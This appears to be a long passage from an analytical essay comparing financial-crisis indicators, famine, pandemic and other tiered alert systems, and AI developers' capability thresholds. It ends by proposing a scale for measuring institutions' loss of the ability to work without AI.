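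They tracked 15 monthly indicators, including exports, reserves, domestic credit and how overvalued the currency was. An indicator signals when it passes its trigger level, and the signal is correct if a crisis follows within 24 months. The trigger level is a percentile of each country's own history. If the trigger for credit growth is the 80th percentile, for example, the indicator signals in the fastest fifth of that country's months. For each indicator, they chose the percentile with the lowest noise-to-signal ratio:

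noise-to-signal ratio = (share of quiet months with a signal) / (share of pre-crisis months with a signal)

Berg and Pattillo (1999), two economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), recalculated these noise-to-signal ratios in *Are Currency Crises Predictable?* for 23 countries from 1970 to April 1995. Currency overvaluation had the best ratio, 0.25, which means it was four times as likely to signal in a pre-crisis month as in a quiet one. Share prices had a ratio of 1.59, so they were more likely to signal in a quiet month than in a pre-crisis one. Kaminsky later combined the indicators into one score, giving the less noisy ones more weight, and used past experience to convert the score into a probability of crisis.

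In July 1997 Thailand let its currency fall, and the crisis spread to Indonesia, Malaysia and South Korea. Berg and Pattillo asked how much this method would have helped someone using it shortly before the crisis. They counted a warning whenever the estimated probability of a crisis was above 25%.

| | Crisis within 24 months | No crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 31 | 52 | 83 |
| No warning | 91 | 286 | 377 |
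| Total | 122 | 338 | 460 |

The method gave a warning in only 25% of the pre-crisis observations. It was still better than guessing, since a crisis followed 37% of its warnings and 24% of the observations without a warning. With the cutoff raised to 50%, the method gave only six warnings, five of them correct, and missed 117 of the 122 pre-crisis observations.

The estimates for individual countries would have misled anyone trying to identify which were most at risk. In 1996 the estimated risk stayed below 17% in Thailand and Indonesia, but it was above 30% in Brazil and the Philippines, neither of which then had a crisis by the method's definition. Brazil's currency did collapse in January 1999, but that was too late to count as a correct prediction.

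Two other models did worse. The model by Jeffrey Frankel and Andrew Rose used yearly data, and the Asian currencies fell so late in 1997 that none of the falls met its definition of a crisis for that year. The model by Jeffrey Sachs, Aaron Tornell and Andrés Velasco had explained 69% of the differences in how hard Mexico's 1994 crisis hit 20 other countries, but the best version that Berg and Pattillo tried explained 5% of the differences in 1997. Tornell then published a modified model that fitted both crises well, but the 1997 results were already known. Berg and Pattillo concluded that a model has to be tested on crises that happen after its design is finished.

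IMF staff began testing several early-warning models in 1999 by tracking their performance as new data came in. *Assessing Early Warning Systems* (Berg, Borensztein and Pattillo, 2004) reported mixed results. One of the two long-horizon models beat guesswork, credit ratings and private analysts' risk scores, while the evidence on the other was unclear. Two short-horizon private-sector models mostly performed poorly. The comparison with ratings and analysts matters because a government that ignores a mediocre model will probably rely on ratings or analysts instead.

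The 2008 financial crisis was another disappointment for early-warning systems. Andrew Rose and Mark Spiegel compared 107 countries to find out why some suffered much more than others. They tested many popular explanations, using data from 2006 and earlier, and could link hardly any to the damage. This made them sceptical of warning systems, which have to predict when a crisis will happen as well as where. However, their analysis left out how a crisis spreads between countries, and some countries that suffered in 2008 had not had a boom of their own.

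### The credit-to-GDP gap

Researchers studying banking crises had more success by focusing on debt. Stock markets had shown little sign of slowing recovery before crashes, but lending often grows unusually fast for years before banks get into trouble. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, measures this with the *credit-to-GDP gap*, which is the debt of households and firms as a percentage of GDP, minus its long-term trend.

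The trend comes from a standard smoothing method called the Hodrick–Prescott filter. If y is the debt ratio in each quarter and τ is the trend, the computer chooses the values of τ that minimise:

Σ(yₜ − τₜ)² + 400,000 × Σ[(τₜ₊₁ − τₜ) − (τₜ − τₜ₋₁)]²

The first sum grows when the trend moves away from the data, and the second grows when the trend bends. Multiplying the second by 400,000 penalizes bending so heavily that the trend changes direction very slowly. Economists studying ordinary business cycles usually multiply by 1,600. The BIS recalculates the trend each quarter from past data only. If debt is 160% of GDP and the trend is 148%, the gap is 12 percentage points.

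*Early warning indicators of banking crises* (Aldasoro, Borio and Drehmann, 2018) chooses the trigger level with the fewest false alarms per correct prediction that still catches at least two thirds of crises. It uses this rule because nobody knows exactly how regulators weigh missed crises against false alarms. A crisis counts as caught if the gap passes the trigger level at any time in the three years before it. Across 30 crises, the best trigger level was 9 points. It caught 80% of them and had a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.257, which implies a false alarm rate of about 21%.

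In British data, a trigger of 9 points would have given warning of both the 1991 and the 2007 crisis, along with some false alarms. A higher trigger would have removed some of the false alarms, but above 11.5 points it would have missed 2007. A lower one would have added false alarms without catching any more crises. A British regulator could hardly have found a reliable level from just two crises, which is why the BIS uses one level for all countries, although this takes no account of differences between them.

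Aldasoro and colleagues also want an indicator to have good timing, stability and ease of interpretation. Good timing means a signal early enough for regulators to act but not so early that they stop believing it. Stability means the signal doesn't fade as the crisis approaches. House prices fail this test because their growth often slows before a crisis. The gap between house prices and their trend had an AUC of 0.72 two years beforehand but only 0.43 in the last quarter, while the credit gap's AUC stayed between 0.75 and 0.81 throughout. Ease of interpretation matters because people tend to ignore signals they don't understand.

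House prices can still help if the rule takes their recent history into account. Aldasoro and colleagues tried a rule that gives a warning when the credit gap passes 4 points and house prices have been more than 11 points above trend at some time in the previous three years. This cut the credit gap's noise-to-signal ratio from 0.257 to 0.209. For an indicator based on the share of income that households and firms spend on servicing debt, adding house prices almost halved the ratio, from 0.224 to 0.118.

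The article also listed the latest warnings, which can be checked against later events in a small test. In June 2017 the gap was above 9 points in Canada, China, Hong Kong and Switzerland. None of them had a systemic banking crisis in the next three years, so by the formal rule all four were false alarms. China's property developers began defaulting on a large scale in 2021, and Credit Suisse had to be rescued in 2023. These events are weak evidence that the gap gave early warning, even though Aldasoro and colleagues had noted that it often signals five to seven years ahead. Credit Suisse had been losing clients after years of scandals, and few warnings would count as false if any trouble within seven years counted as a hit.

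### What is wrong with the trend

Because the trend moves slowly, it can hide a new boom that follows an old one. In June 2017 Spain's debt ratio was 50.7 points below trend, because the trend still reflected the lending boom that had ended in 2008. With the trend unchanged, debt would have had to rise by almost 60% of GDP to reach the trigger level. The opposite problem arises when debt grows steadily for decades, because the trend rises with it. Aldasoro and colleagues suggest that debt payments may be a better indicator in such cases.

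Rochelle Edge and Ralf Meisenzahl found in 2011 that later revisions to the US credit-to-GDP gap were as large as the gap itself, mostly because new data move the end of the trend. The BIS can reply that it tests the gap as first calculated, and that this version has predicted crises reasonably well. That is a good reason to use the trigger level as a rule of thumb, but a weaker reason to treat the gap as a measure of how much debt is excessive.

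### A 40% chance of crisis

Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Predictable Financial Crises* against the view that financial crises are largely unpredictable, which is shared by Hank Paulson, Tim Geithner and Ben Bernanke, who led the American response in 2008. They studied 42 countries from 1950 to 2016 and looked for periods when credit and asset prices had both risen fast over the previous three years. For businesses, this meant credit growth in the top fifth of the sample and share-price growth in the top third. They applied the same test to household credit and house prices.

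After such a boom, a country had about a 40% chance of a financial crisis within three years, compared with 7% in normal times. The chance within one year was only 13% or 14%, so governments usually had some time to act. The results were similar when the researchers defined fast growth using only earlier data, and when they left out 2008 and later years. Claudio Borio and Philip Lowe had already reported in 2002 that credit and asset prices together predicted banking crises.

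Greenwood and colleagues also offer an explanation for why some countries without a boom had a crisis in 2008. Germany had no boom in 2007, but about a third of the countries in the sample did. With those booms included, the model estimated a 37% chance that Germany would have a crisis within three years, and it had one in 2008.

The share of false alarms reveals little about an indicator unless one also knows how often crises follow when there is no warning. A 40% chance of a crisis after a credit and asset-price boom means that 60% of such warnings are false, and Berg and Pattillo found almost the same share, 63%, for the currency model. But a boom raised the chance of a crisis almost sixfold, while a warning from the currency model raised it only from 24% to 37%. The comparison somewhat favors the banking study, because the currency model was tested on a crisis that its designers had not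 yet seen.

After such a warning, a policymaker following the cost rule used earlier to choose trigger levels can justify spending up to 40% of the loss a response would avert, compared with 7% in normal times. Greenwood and colleagues conclude that never acting makes sense only if false alarms are extremely, perhaps implausibly, costly compared with missed crises.

Acting on these warnings may still be uncomfortable. If warnings are independent, an official who acts on three of them has about a 22% chance that all three are false. Some warnings also look false for years before they come true. American households were in a boom by this definition from 2002 to 2006, and the crisis came in 2007, so the warnings of 2002 and 2003 were too early to count as correct. Officials also can't rely on warnings alone, because 36% of the crises in the sample had none in the previous three years.

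### Nothing to release in March 2020

After 2008, international regulators connected the credit gap to a policy called the *countercyclical capital buffer*. Banks have to fund part of their lending with their owners' money, known as capital, which absorbs losses. The buffer is an extra requirement that regulators raise during a boom and drop in a downturn, so that banks can take losses and keep lending. The international guide sets it at zero when the gap is below 2 points and at 2.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets (its loans and investments, with riskier ones counting for more) when the gap is above 10. Between those levels it rises in a straight line:

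buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8

A gap of 6 points, for example, gives a buffer of 1.25%. National regulators may depart from the guide if other evidence points elsewhere.

European regulators had built up only a small countercyclical capital buffer before the pandemic. *Using the countercyclical capital buffer to build resilience early in the cycle* (2025), a joint report by the European Central Bank and the European Systemic Risk Board, puts it at 0.3% of risk-weighted assets across the EU at the end of 2019. Most member states had a small buffer or none. When the authorities relaxed their rules in 2020, they freed €140 billion of capital for euro-area banks, but only €12 billion of it came from this buffer.

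No credit indicator could have predicted a pandemic. The credit-to-GDP gap was designed to detect lending booms, and the BIS researchers had warned that it doesn't cover other dangers. It was a mistake to make the countercyclical capital buffer depend mainly on one kind of signal, because banks would need the buffer in any large shock. Credit indicators also reveal risks late. Danish authorities revised their approach in 2017 partly because this delay encouraged inaction. Once a regulator decides to raise the buffer, banks normally get another 12 months to comply.

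Regulators therefore began to require a buffer even in normal times, an approach they call "positive neutral". Britain was first, and by January 2025, 17 of the 30 countries in the European Economic Area had followed, mostly with targets between 0.5% and 2%. They most often explained that they might fail to recognise a growing risk and that they wanted the buffer in place on time. Most expect to start requiring capital earlier than before, but not to require more of it at the peak of a boom.

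Some countries hold back because they find the legal basis unclear or think another tool suits unexpected shocks better. Italy has used a separate systemic risk buffer. But the benefit could be large. In a theoretical model cited by the Florence School of Banking and Finance, lowering the capital requirement by one percentage point in bad times raises lending by up to 10%.

By 31 March 2026, 25 countries had introduced or announced a buffer above zero (ESRB, 2026), and 17 were still using the normal-times approach. Euro-area banks held €82.4 billion more in these buffers in late 2025 than three years earlier. Poland's rate was due to reach 2% in September 2026 and Spain's 1% in October. Greece shows how far regulators have moved away from the gap. The Greek gap has been negative since 2012 and stood at −21.0 points in the third quarter of 2025 (To Manifesto, 2026), so the guide still gives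 a buffer of zero. The Greek authorities nevertheless set a 0.5% buffer from October 2026.

Regulators still respond to booms, but the countercyclical capital buffer no longer depends entirely on them recognising one in time. The Czech central bank raised its buffer rate by a quarter of a percentage point in June 2026 because of strong lending, rising debt and higher house prices, as RTTNews' *Czech Central Bank Raises Countercyclical Capital Buffer Rate* reports.

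In July 2026 the ECB's *Governing Council statement on macroprudential policies* (2026) advised national authorities to keep their existing buffers, and found no sign that capital requirements were restricting lending. That suggests the buffers do little harm in normal times, although the ECB has long favoured larger ones. The EU plans to reform its banking rules by early 2027, according to Euronews' *EU plans banking reform by early 2027 to unlock billions in investment* (2026). The ECB supports simplifying them as long as banks remain equally resilient. The larger buffers have not yet faced a shock like March 2020, so nobody knows whether banks would use the released capital to lend.

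### Dozens of crises, and none

Financial researchers can test their indicators because financial crises recur. Berg and Pattillo had data on about 70 currency crises, and the study by Greenwood and colleagues covers roughly 50 banking crises. These samples are still small. If the BIS trigger level caught 24 of 30 crises, its true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 90%. The uncertainty is even larger than that range suggests, because many of those crises were part of the same global collapse in 2008.

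Researchers on gradual disempowerment have no completed cases, and they would also have to agree on what counts as one, without an event like a bank run to mark its date. Agreeing is difficult even for banking crises. Greenwood and colleagues compare three lists of past crises and find that one includes British crises in 1984 and 1995 that the other two leave out. Adding or removing a few such cases can change which trigger level looks best.

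Failed attempts to take work back from AI could substitute for some of the missing cases, but a pattern found in a few hundred tax offices and hospitals may be unreliable when applied to a whole state. In finance, a model that explained the aftershocks of Mexico's crisis very well was almost useless for the Asian crisis two and a half years later, although both crises involved currencies, banks and foreign lenders.

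The normal-times buffer is easier to adapt than the credit gap because it works without a forecast. An agency could do the equivalent by keeping a permanent reserve of staff who can work without AI and enlarging it when its indicators worsen. Unlike a bank's capital, that reserve would not last through ten quiet years unless the staff had real work to do.

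## Tying alert levels to action, and how tiered systems have fared

When a regulator raises the countercyclical buffer, banks must hold more capital. Most warning systems outside banking don't force anyone to act. They sort danger into a few tiers and depend on governments, donors or the public to respond when the level rises.

### Famine

The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC) has five phases: minimal, stressed, crisis, emergency and famine. Analysts from governments, UN agencies and charities agree on a phase for each area. Under IPC (2025), an area is in famine when at least 20% of households have an extreme lack of food, at least 30% of children under five are acutely malnourished, and at least 2 in every 10,000 people die each day. At that rate, about 7% of the population would die in a year.

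An independent Famine Review Committee checks the evidence before anyone announces a famine. The US-funded Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET, 2024) explains that war often prevents surveys, so a "Famine Likely" category covers places with too little data.

Each phase has a recommended aim, such as protecting livelihoods in phase 3 and saving lives in phase 4, but no phase obliges anyone to send food or money. An early version of the scale, published by the UN food agency FAO, listed "irreversible livelihood asset stripping" under phase 4, meaning that families have sold the animals and tools they would need to recover. Help can prevent that loss if it arrives in phase 3, but by phase 5 it mostly keeps people alive.

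The 2011 famine in Somalia tested the system. Analysts began warning in August 2010, when a La Niña made poor rains likely, and in March 2011 they warned that famine was possible if the spring rains failed too. The UN declared famine on 20 July, 11 months after the first warnings, and funding rose sharply only after that. Francesco Checchi and Courtland Robinson later estimated that about 258,000 people died as a result of the crisis, roughly half of them before the declaration. More warnings would probably not have helped much, because the armed group al-Shabaab controlled much of the south and had expelled many aid agencies, and American anti-terrorism rules made others afraid to work there.

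When Somalia faced famine again in 2017, donors paid much earlier, which may be why no famine followed. In 2022 Somalia again avoided a famine classification, but researchers estimated that the drought still caused about 43,000 deaths that year. A government that waits for a famine classification (phase 5) before acting can therefore fail to respond to a disaster.

Some researchers want to change the criteria for this reason. Nutrition Insight's *Experts call for famine mortality measure overhaul* describes an article in *The Lancet* arguing that mass starvation can go unclassified for long periods because the death rate hasn't reached the threshold. The researchers add that the threshold was meant for rural Africa and is poorly suited to middle-income cities. A lower threshold would give earlier warning but also make famine declarations more common, and donors might then take each one less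 seriously.

In August 2025 the Famine Review Committee of the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC) confirmed famine in and around Gaza City. Israel rejected the finding. More food came in after the October ceasefire, and by December the IPC no longer classified any part of Gaza as in famine. Classification led to less improvement in Sudan, whose government had withdrawn from the IPC in December 2024. Action Against Hunger's *What is famine* lists two Sudanese regions in famine as of November 2025 and 20 more areas at risk.

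WFP's *Risk of Famine persists* (2026) reports that 19.5 million people in Sudan, two in every five, were in IPC phase 3 or worse by May 2026. In October the IPC issued an alert for Darfur and Kordofan. A World Health Organization press release carried by allAfrica (2026) lists inadequate humanitarian funding, war and drought among the causes of the deterioration. Donors had by then received years of warnings about Sudan. *UN warns famine risks rising as hunger hotspots increase* (Schoenthaler, 2026) reports that the list of places where the UN expects hunger to worsen grew from 13 in June to 16 in November.

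Alert levels can also come down. In September 2026, IPC's *SOMALIA* (2026) warned of a new famine risk as El Niño brought floods. In November, an IPC update found that the risk was receding for displaced people around Baidoa. The update doesn't show that the September warning was wrong, because that warning described a plausible worst case.

The warning system needs funding too. FEWS NET went offline in January 2025 when the United States froze foreign aid, and its reports did not return for months.

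### Pandemics

In 2009 the World Health Organization (WHO) used six pandemic phases, based on how far a new flu virus had spread. Phase 5 meant sustained outbreaks in at least two countries in one WHO region, and phase 6 meant there was also an outbreak in a second region. Swine flu met the definition of phase 6 on 11 June, less than seven weeks after the WHO first raised the phase.

The WHO's phases did not depend on how dangerous the virus was, and this one was milder than feared. Later estimates put deaths in the first year at between about 150,000 and 575,000, which is similar to ordinary flu, although far more of the victims were young. The phases didn't legally bind governments, but several had signed vaccine contracts that took effect at phase 6. France ordered 94 million doses but vaccinated about 6 million people.

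Critics accused the WHO of exaggerating the danger, and the *British Medical Journal* reported that some of its advisers had ties to drug companies. In 2011 an independent review led by Harvey Fineberg found no evidence of wrongdoing, but it criticised the phases as needlessly complex and faulted the WHO for lacking a consistent way to describe severity. In 2013 the WHO replaced the phases with four broader ones and told countries to base their actions on their own risk assessments. That makes a costly overreaction less likely, but a change of phase no longer commits anyone to much action.

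A separate alarm, the "public health emergency of international concern", has legal standing under the International Health Regulations. The WHO's director-general declares one, on a committee's advice, when an extraordinary event could spread disease between countries and may need a coordinated response. The director-general can then issue non-binding recommendations to countries.

The WHO's emergency committee split on 22 and 23 January 2020 over whether the new coronavirus was an international emergency. The director-general declared one on 30 January, when there were fewer than 100 confirmed cases and no deaths outside China. That was early enough to be useful, but most governments waited. Many took strong measures only after 11 March, when the WHO called the outbreak a pandemic, a word that then had no legal meaning in the International Health Regulations. An independent panel set up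 by the WHO later called February a lost month.

Amended regulations took effect in September 2025 and added a higher level, the "pandemic emergency". A disease qualifies if it meets, or is at high risk of meeting, each of three conditions: spreading widely, overwhelming health systems, and causing substantial social or economic disruption. It must also require much closer international coordination. Because high risk is enough for the first three, the WHO can act before the damage is done. Declaring a pandemic emergency still doesn't let the WHO force governments to close schools or send money. The United States has rejected the amendments.

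### Payments without a meeting

Agreeing on a payment formula in advance is one way to avoid waiting for slow donors. After the West African Ebola epidemic, the World Bank created an insurance fund that would pay poor countries once an outbreak met set criteria. For Ebola, one criterion was at least 20 deaths in a second country. The outbreak that began in Congo in 2018 never met that criterion, though it killed more than 2,000 people. The fund paid $196 million for COVID-19, but only in April 2020, partly because its rules required a 12-week wait from the start of the outbreak.

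Malawi had a similar experience with drought insurance in 2016. The insurer's model assumed that farmers grew a slower-maturing maize than most did, so it estimated little damage even though about 6.5 million people needed food aid. The insurer corrected the assumption and paid $8 million, many months late. The UN's emergency fund did better in Somalia in 2020, when it released $15 million based on hunger projections.

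Automatic payment prevents arguments from delaying the money, but a badly chosen criterion can also delay it. Someone should be able to release the money when the formula has plainly failed, but a power to block payment would let arguments delay it again.

### Terror alerts, the Doomsday Clock and coral bleaching

In March 2002 the United States introduced five colour-coded terror alert levels, from green to red. The attorney general, and later the homeland security secretary, set the level by judging intelligence the public couldn't see. Federal agencies had to prepare measures for each colour, while states and cities were only encouraged to. Mayors estimated in 2003 that an orange alert cost cities about $70 million a week.

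The national threat level in the US color-coded terrorism alert system never went below yellow, so people had no way to tell a normal day from a worrying one, and the warnings rarely told them what to do. A government task force found in 2009 that many people were indifferent to the system or didn't trust it. The system that replaced it in 2011 issues alerts that describe the threat, recommend precautions and expire on a stated date.

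The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has set the Doomsday Clock since 1947. A board of experts judges how close humanity is to destroying itself and expresses this as minutes or seconds to midnight. In January 2026 it chose 85 seconds, the closest yet. The clock is better understood as a way to get attention than as an alarm, because no setting requires anyone to do anything and there is no formula that outsiders could check. It also stayed at seven minutes during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, perhaps the closest the world has come to nuclear war, because the board didn't meet in time to change it.

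The coral bleaching scale, by contrast, is almost purely mechanical. Satellites measure how far the sea exceeds its usual summer maximum, and the US ocean agency NOAA adds up the excess over 12 weeks. Two weeks at 2°C above the maximum count as 4 "degree heating weeks". The top level used to start at 8, where some corals die. In 2023 parts of the Caribbean passed 20, so the same alert covered both damaged reefs and reefs that might lose nearly all their coral. NOAA then added three more levels, the highest starting at 20. Reef managers don't have to respond to the alerts, though some in Florida moved corals into tanks on land in the summer of 2023.

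### Capability thresholds in AI companies

Several AI developers have published frameworks that tie safeguards to what their models can do. Each developer lists dangerous capabilities, tests new models for them, and describes the protections each one requires. In May 2025 Anthropic added protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make certain weapons, though it had not established that the model could do so.

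The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers four areas, including weapons development and sabotage. For models that could help amateurs make known chemical or biological weapons, the safeguards include filters that block dangerous requests, limits on who can bypass those filters, and security against theft. For models that could replace scarce experts in developing new weapons, the company extends similar protections to more uses. For models that people rely on heavily enough for sabotage to be a serious danger, the company plans to report on their capabilities and how it monitors them.

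The fourth area is automated research. The threshold is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met if the company can "observe or expect" AI progress at twice the baseline rate, automation plausibly explains much of the increase, and further acceleration seems likely. If a normal year's progress is equivalent to having 9 times as much computing power, a year at twice that rate is equivalent to having 81 times as much.

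Anthropic's plan for this threshold includes ambitious security research, keeping and analysing logs of all critical AI development, testing whether models have dangerous tendencies, and publishing the findings for outside review. A more demanding list covers what the whole industry should do, such as ensuring that even a malicious chief executive couldn't use the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it can't commit to following that list unilaterally. In earlier versions of the plan, it promised to keep its own models' risk acceptable whatever competitors did. It dropped the promise in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace.

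According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic still commits to pursuing its published safety goals at this threshold regardless of what competitors do. But the policy describes those goals as public targets and "not hard commitments".

### What happened in November 2026

On 10 November 2026, shortly before its shares began trading, Anthropic told investors that it had met the automated-research threshold. The filing, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), based this finding on expected future models and the overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the earlier one is about a single model and the filing is about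 where research is heading.

Zinner reports that METR calculated that Anthropic's private figures for the summer implied progress at 1.97 times the baseline rate, just below the threshold of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by then. METR's own estimate for October was too uncertain to show whether Anthropic was above or below it.

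Counting expectations makes sense for an early warning. Anthropic acknowledges in the filing that much of the evidence comes from lagging indicators, and that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until after it happened. Relief agencies also act on projected famines, but those projections come with published evidence, whereas the filing doesn't specify which models Anthropic expects, how much they will speed up research, or when. Zinner found no separate announcement of the finding in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, and the public learned of it from a document written for investors.

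On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The delay could grow if progress by January was unsatisfactory (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). It would also wait 14 days before using any model that advances the frontier to help improve later ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

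It is unclear whether the threshold caused any of this. Amodei called the delay proactive, and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, doesn't connect it to the threshold either. Anthropic had also taken at least one measure planned for the threshold before the finding. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that by 6 October, five weeks earlier, the company had built an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards.

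Critics had expected little from the policy. The blogger Mowshowitz called it "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Two weeks before the finding, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic would not slow down on its own and that its business plan depended on AI improving AI. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters, calling for a ban on using AI to build more capable successors.

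*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) defends the company's approach, arguing that a leading developer can move others towards safer practices, and that halting AI altogether is neither feasible nor desirable because authoritarian states might then build it first. Lotz quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

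The delay counts against the prediction that Anthropic would never slow down on its own. The delay is weaker evidence that the tier works, because the company wrote the criteria, judged whether it had met them and chose the response. A stronger test would be a case where a threshold required the company to act against its wishes.

These tiers also mostly track what models can do, rather than gradual disempowerment. A benefits office could lose the ability to work without AI by using a model that crosses none of them. The sabotage threshold comes closest to measuring this, because it depends partly on how heavily people rely on AI. Anthropic also warns in its filing that its staff may find the company's AI-run processes hard to understand and control, but no tier measures how much of that work they could take back.

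### Whether false alarms erode trust

In laboratory experiments in the 1980s, the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz told people to expect an electric shock and then cancelled it. The next warning frightened them less. Evidence from real disasters is more mixed. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) studied American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of recent warnings had been false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%. The areas may differ in other ways, but this is serious evidence that people stop heeding warnings after false alarms.

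False alarms seem to affect people's responses to hurricane warnings less than their responses to tornado warnings. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter (1998) surveyed South Carolina residents after two storms in 1996 that prompted evacuation orders but largely spared the area. Few said that the earlier false alarm affected their later decision. People can watch a hurricane approach on television for days and understand why it turned away, whereas a tornado warning gives them minutes.

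How officials express warnings may matter more than how many prove correct. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015) asked volunteers to decide whether to salt roads against ice. Reducing false alarms increased the volunteers' trust only slightly, but telling them the probability of freezing helped them make better decisions. An agency that expects four out of five alarms to be false should probably publish that figure in advance.

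None of these studies covers officials who retrain staff for years because of a warning about AI and never learn whether they needed to. Those officials might trust such warnings for longer if the training was useful anyway.

### Building a scale for lost influence

| System | Criteria | What the top level obliges | Automatic funding | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famine phases | Hunger, malnutrition and deaths | Nothing | None from the scale itself | Late response in 2011, earlier in 2017 |
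| WHO flu phases | Geographic spread | Nothing legally | None, but vaccine contracts took effect | Surplus vaccine and a dispute in 2009 |
| WHO emergency | Expert judgement of international risk | Little, as advice isn't binding | None | Most governments waited in February 2020 |
| US terror colours | Judgement of secret intelligence | Measures by federal agencies | None | Abandoned in 2011 |
| Doomsday Clock | Judgement | Nothing | None | Attention |
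| Coral alerts | Accumulated heat | Nothing | None | Scale too short by 2023 |
| Anthropic's research threshold | Speed of AI progress, observed or expected | The company's own plan | None | Training delay, link unclear |

The systems in the table include good measurements and judgement, but almost no obligations to act. A scale for people's loss of influence would need legal duties more like those on banks. It would also have to require the most effort before the top level is reached, while experienced staff are still available. The sketch below applies such a scale to the benefits office in the earlier example, whose clients can go 14 days without payments. The numbers are invented, and the worse of the two measures sets the level.

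| Level | Cases staff can handle without AI | Time to restore manual work | What must happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% or more | Up to 7 days | Yearly drills and published scores |
| 2 | 55–64% | 8–10 days | Quarterly drills and a funded recovery plan |
| 3 | 40–54% | 11–14 days | No new delegation; a reserve fund pays for hiring and training |
| 4 | 10–39% | 15–60 days | Staff take back cases in stages under outside supervision |
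| 5 | Under 10% | Over 60 days, or unknown | Parliament decides whether to rebuild the service |

Funding begins at Level 3, which is the main difference from how donors have treated famine. Levels 4 and 5 are separate because rebuilding a weakened office is much easier than replacing one that no longer exists. NOAA extended its coral scale for a similar reason.

An independent committee should set the level, because the office and its minister both gain from delegating. The committee would need a legal right to run drills, because otherwise an office could avoid a bad classification by refusing access. It could raise the level on a forecast alone, provided it published the forecast and later reported whether it had come true. Unlike a terror alert, the level shouldn't expire on a set date, because a terror threat can pass on its own but staff don't regain a skill just because time has passed.

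A national version would be harder. An average across 500 offices could hide a court system at level 5, so the government would have to publish the number of essential services at each level. The scale would still cover only institutions that can hold a drill. Nobody can switch off AI for a week to test whether a culture or an electorate still thinks for itself. Assessing those parts of human influence would require judgement more like that behind the Doomsday Clock, along with published reasons and some duty to respond.
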